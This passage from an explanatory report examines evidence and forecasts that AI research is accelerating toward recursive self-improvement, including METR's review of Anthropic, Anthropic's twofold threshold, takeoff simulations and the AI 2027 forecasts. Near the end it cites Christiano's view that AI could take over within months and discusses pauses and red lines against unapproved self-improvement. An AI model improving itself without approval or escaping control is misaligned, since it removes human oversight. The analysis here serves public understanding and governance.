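| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
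| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Progress in the latest year was 1.9 times as fast as before, so the year brought almost two years of progress at the earlier pace. Unreleased models account for part of this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after it. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

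The speedup figure is 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 for all developers, a gap that could arise if Anthropic was catching up. For example, suppose Anthropic's best model used to gain 10 points a year while the best model from any company gained 13.6, and both now gain 19. Anthropic's rate of progress has then risen 1.9-fold and the frontier's only 1.4-fold. METR considers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own record might be the better guide.

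Combined figures for several companies can instead overstate acceleration. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

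METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess and the 1.9-fold estimate are both right, AI has added about 70% of the old pace and other causes about 20%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal Slack polls, some staff estimated AI's effect at as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

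METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This weakens an explanation from the spring, when *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large training run, after which progress would slow again. The essay also warned that Anthropic might optimise its models for the benchmarks in its own index. METR takes that possibility seriously and adds that those benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

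A new kind of model could also have raised the pace once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, and Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so reasoning models should have raised the earlier pace too and are not enough to explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

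To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic could also refuse requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

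Outsiders can therefore assess the benchmark-based argument, but not METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and criticise the redactions, so Anthropic probably did not dictate the result. METR also took a risk by criticising the redactions, since other companies might give it less access in future.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress." Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

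In April, Anthropic described its acceleration from AI as "well short" of a sustained doubling. Its risk report of August 2026, which covers February to July, again put the company below that threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the public version as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code and made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. A security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company was less confident in this rating than in February because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

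*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could easily take to mean 1.3.

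METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

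Cotra thinks METR's findings already put Anthropic past the threshold. That is plausible, but it depends on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly in that period, which METR says is possible, 1.9 times the average could be well under twice the fastest rate.

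### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, perhaps tenfold. The argument has three steps.

In the first, Cotra separates software from training compute. Suppose each contributed half of the growth in effective compute before the acceleration. For that growth to double while training compute keeps growing as before, software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total, so software must improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

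The second step is to work out how much labour uplift a given software speedup requires. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software research rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need a fourfold uplift to double the pace and a ninefold uplift to triple it.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about tenfold. She compares this to a time bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve more than having ten times the staff.

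The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range of METR's estimates, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
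| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

If the pace is 1.4, the figure for all developers, the required uplift is close to what Kwa inferred from code output. If the pace is 1.9, the required uplift is more than twice as high. This doesn't contradict Kwa's rule of thumb that an uplift of 3.5 doubles the pace, because Kwa is describing the pace of research, while Cotra is describing how fast models improve, and part of that improvement comes from larger training runs.

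The second step also assumes that Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips used for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as many of those as it would have had on the old trend, the uplift needed for a pace of 1.9 would fall from 7.8 to 3.9. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

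Cotra notes that an uplift of ten is surprisingly close to the figure of about 12 from Anthropic's staff. That agreement is less impressive because developers METR studied once mistook a slowdown for a speed-up. Predictions of little acceleration have also done badly. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

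Cotra's most dramatic conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on whether today's acceleration causes more acceleration. The staff estimates can show how much this matters, although they are too unreliable for a forecast. They rose from about 4 in March to at most 12 in October, which is at most a tripling in seven months.

One way to extend this trend is to assume that uplift triples every seven months, whatever the models can do. The other is to assume that it triples each time the models make another 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace, which is about how much they made in those seven months at twice that pace. In the second case, faster progress brings the next tripling sooner. The table uses Cotra's first two steps in both cases, starting from an uplift of 12.

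| Months after October 2026 | Pace if uplift follows the calendar | Pace if uplift follows capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times the old pace | 2.2 times |
| 6 | 3.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 9 | 4 times | 6.7 times |
| 12 | 4.9 times | 28 times |
| 13 | 5.3 times | Infinite |

On the calendar path, the first year brings about 3.4 years of progress at the old pace. If that pace was a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, growth reaches about 3% a day after 12 months. On the capability path, growth passes 100% a day about five days before the equation reaches infinity. Both paths start from the same evidence, and after six months they still differ less than the lower and upper ends of METR's estimate for the past year.

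Tying uplift to capability rather than to time is the more natural assumption, since engineers get faster when they receive a better model. But both columns omit Cotra's third step, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. If so, software progress at 2.8 times the old pace needs inputs to grow 3^2.8, or 22-fold, a year. Hiring and new chips supply a threefold increase, so AI has to supply the other sevenfold. Because AI's contribution grows with the square root of labour uplift, that uplift would have to rise about 50-fold a year, or tenfold in seven months, whereas the reported uplift only tripled.

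By this arithmetic, Anthropic's progress should already be falling back towards its old pace. But Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. The difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than the rough figures imply, or the past year may have been what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The next points on Anthropic's index should help show which explanation is right. If the acceleration compounds, by April 2027 the models should be improving about four times as fast as they were before October 2025, but if it was a spurt, they should be improving less than twice as fast.

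The calculation also ignores how long each round takes. On the capability path, the last month before infinity would contain more progress than the year before it, but a frontier training run has usually taken longer than a month. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it is best read as a reason to watch the next few months closely.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI makes research much faster, the effect might also be visible in public records of discoveries. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the data series they could find and checked whether the slopes had changed. The discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count. Optimisations, meaning improvements to algorithms and code, had not accelerated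 dramatically.

Security may have advanced first because it is easy to check whether an attack works, and because existing software contains a vast number of undiscovered flaws. Optimisations are just as easy to check, but once researchers have found the obvious ones, each further gain may take much more work. Optimisations are also the category closest to the work that makes AI more efficient, so their slow growth is some evidence against a strong software loop, at least up to the summer.

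The finding for mathematics is already out of date. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the first substantially faster algorithms for two basic computing problems, based on a proof found by an internal Anthropic model. Such results show that AI can make original discoveries, but they don't necessarily speed up AI research. For one of the two problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the exponent of the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead.

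Cunningham and Rush could count only published optimisations. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, so the optimisations that matter most for recursive self-improvement are the least likely to appear in the data.

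## Forecasts of how fast the loop would run

A forecast of recursive self-improvement has to estimate when AI will do all the research and how fast progress will be afterwards. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's simulation estimates only the speed. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model also give dates, which their makers have moved both earlier and later by years.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

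The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts when a company first uses AI that can do all its research. For each human researcher, the company has 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. The simulation keeps the stock of chips fixed, and its outcome depends largely on three parameters.

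| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Estimates of the initial speed-up come from several rough methods. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was a factor of 28. A Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 15. In that calculation, thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5, but having 30 times as many researchers contributes only 2.8 because they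 partly duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. They think AI could not make thirty years of progress in one year without a new paradigm. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and getting from there to o3 took another three.

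Converting the results to daily rates makes them easier to compare with the illustration. If the recent pace were 1% a day, three years' worth of progress in one year would average about 3% a day.

| Progress made in one year | Average rate | Davidson and Houlden's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth | About 3% a day | About 60% likely |
| 10 years' worth | About 10% a day | About 20% likely |
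| 30 years' worth | About 30% a day | Needs a new paradigm |
| 100 years' worth | About 100% a day | – |
| 1,000 years' worth | About 1000% a day | – |

Progress could be faster over periods shorter than a year. In the simulation, there is about a 10% chance of ten years of progress within four months, which is thirty times the recent pace, or about 30% a day.

The simulation limits total progress more tightly than its speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, growing 0.8% a day. At the median settings, full automation cuts the doubling time to 11 days, or growth of about 6% a day, and each doubling then speeds up progress by only 3% or 4% at first. With every setting at its most favourable value, the first doubling takes three days, and software is doubling daily after a little over a week. About two days later, its growth passes 1000% a day.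 This run would use up most of the remaining 16 years' worth of progress within two weeks.

The equations can produce the illustration's rates, but only for a few days and under extreme assumptions. New models would also have to take over the research within hours, which no company can do today. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

The simulation also assumes a sudden change from human to AI researchers. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the more generous values they gave r and the room for improvement in that variant.

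### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known forecast with dates. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The writers later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

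AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides AI progress into milestones. A "superhuman coder" can do the coding of the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the same for all AI research. For each gap between milestones, the forecast estimates how long people would need to close it without AI, then how much AI would shorten that time.

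For example, a reader of Interconnects who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible suggests that people might need five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 estimates that the coder would make research 5 times as fast and the researcher would make it 417 times as fast. If the speed-up stayed at 5 times, the five years of work would take one year. If it rose exponentially from 5 to 417 as the work progressed, the work would take less than three months. The result depends on guesses about both the amount of work and the speed-up, and the forecasters acknowledged that they had to rely on intuitive judgement because they lacked evidence.

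In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the automation of coding, then the automation of "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then the intelligence explosion. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

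The model has 33 parameters, some of which strongly affect its forecast. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check but does not necessarily make its date more accurate.

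*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that relies less on time horizons and instead extrapolates coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineering alone. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, of which AI contributed 1, and guessed that AI's contribution doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, or an AI contribution of 19. Reaching that level would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

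Kokotajlo got similar dates from company revenue and time horizons, which made him more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

The forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion or comparable AI moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the AI 2027 scenario. By January 2026, his median had moved to December 2030. The forecasters then began moving their dates earlier.

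| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding agents. Even in August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November, both forecasters expected a more advanced milestone within about a year.

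In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and calculated that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario has been too fast so far, though much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. The comparison tests only the years before the predicted explosion, and the forecasters graded themselves.

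METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the latest change in the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. They then estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
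| Staff estimates of labour uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of work that Claude automates at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research per index point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent, because they all rely on recent trends and several use figures from one company. The February date is especially fragile because keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate selects a small group of unusually fast ones. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If the true speed-up is 1.3, which wouldn't surprise METR, those fast runs are probably the wrong ones to keep. Selecting runs that also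 show a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date, because their growth is slower.

Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

### What researchers expect, and how past forecasts have done

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four others had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

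Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

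Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched past objections fail. Sceptics replied that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that firm believers are more likely to take jobs there.

The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many researchers hold each view. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to accept an invitation. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as AI development that leads to "exponential growth" in capabilities and eventually needs no people. Steady growth of 1% a day is exponential, so someone who accepts that such an explosion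 is possible doesn't necessarily expect growth of 100% a day.

Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months.

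This record is a good reason not to dismiss fast forecasts just because they sound extreme. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, since a forecaster who expected steady exponential growth could also have predicted those 18 months correctly.

### The companies' targets and odds

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a goal rather than a forecast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss it, according to the news summary site The Gentle Light.

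Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. A later Anthropic timeline, in *When AI builds itself*, gives only "20XX?" as the date for full automation, the stage at which AI builds and trains its own successors.

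Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, he argues that many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours. The best AI system's time horizon had reached about 12 hours by then, so he concludes that AI can now handle such work.

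OpenAI's later figures cast doubt on that step. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of much shorter tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Clark could still be right about 2028, because that rate was rising quickly.

The companies also have a financial interest in these predictions, because the prospect of automated research can attract investors and staff. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise about $20 billion every year. But company leaders see unreleased models and internal data, and Todd's comparison suggests that outsiders have made less accurate forecasts by discounting these leaders' views too heavily.

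### The case for a gradual course

Many people who expect AI to automate much of AI research still doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow. One scientist at a frontier AI company expected self-improvement to develop much more gradually than people imagine. The scientist told Field and colleagues that people wrongly think of it as something absent today that will suddenly start working.

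Anthropic also considers a partly automated loop the most likely next stage, with AI doing most of the development work while people choose research directions and judge the results. Companies would keep getting more efficient, but the work left to people would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, already have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. The company considers a stall at today's level less likely, though it accepts that its exponential trends might be S-curves.

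Another objection is that automating AI research may not quickly produce AI that matches experts in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's assessment is evidence about whether AI research will be automated, but not about what the automated researchers could then achieve. To match the best experts in other fields, AI may need data that people can collect only by using AI in those fields. The AI Futures Model treats matching those experts as one more milestone in AI research. An AI company could therefore build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect, and still take years to build AI that outperforms experts in medicine or law.

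ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much difference hard-to-check work could make. This variant of the November model splits research taste into two skills. The first is predicting which gains in small experiments will carry over to large ones, which researchers can test. The second is recognising whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check.

In the original model, all research taste improves by three standard deviations, a measure of how much researchers differ, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for the first skill but cuts it to half a standard deviation for the second. This moves the expected date of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029, which is still very soon. The slower rate is an assumption, so the new date is no better established than the old one.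 But the variant shows that the forecast can shift by 20 months depending on how fast AI improves at a skill that benchmarks hardly measure.

Forethought contrasts its simulation with the views of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude, or about one year of ordinary progress. Even if that tenfold improvement came within a month, growth would average only about 8% a day before the explosion ended.

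Short bursts, slow hard-to-check work and obstacles outside AI research would all make progress more gradual, but in different ways. If Tadepalli is right, for example, AI research could keep accelerating while AI's abilities in other fields lag behind. If the improvements run out, AI research itself should slow. A single index of capabilities would not show either pattern, so forecasters would need to measure AI research and other work separately.

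### Deliberate slowing

People could also choose to slow the loop. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until companies are much better at controlling and securing their systems.

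Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It doesn't think a pause by one company would achieve much, because a less cautious rival could take the lead. An effective agreement would have to cover companies in several countries and specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that past arms-control systems took decades to build.

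Governments could instead set "red lines" that trigger a response. Field and colleagues cite a consensus statement from Beijing under which no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Their interviewees disagreed about whether such limits would work. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, may miss the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, and their ideas included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Governments would need that information to know when to act, although reports alone would not slow AI development.

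Almost all the forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. *AI 2027* includes an alternative ending in which developers slow down, but its forecasts of technical progress do not estimate how likely that is.

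The AI Futures Project says its dates apply if development goes as fast as technically possible, which it considers more informative than guessing how governments will react. This makes sense for people deciding whether to intervene, since they need to know what would happen if they did nothing. But readers can easily mistake the dates for ordinary predictions. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 49%.

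Even a modest delay could slow growth substantially if it applied to every round. In the earlier example with a seven-day minimum per round, growth levels off at about 10% a day. If people reviewed every new model for 30 days before letting it do research, each round would take 37 days and growth would fall to 1.9% a day.
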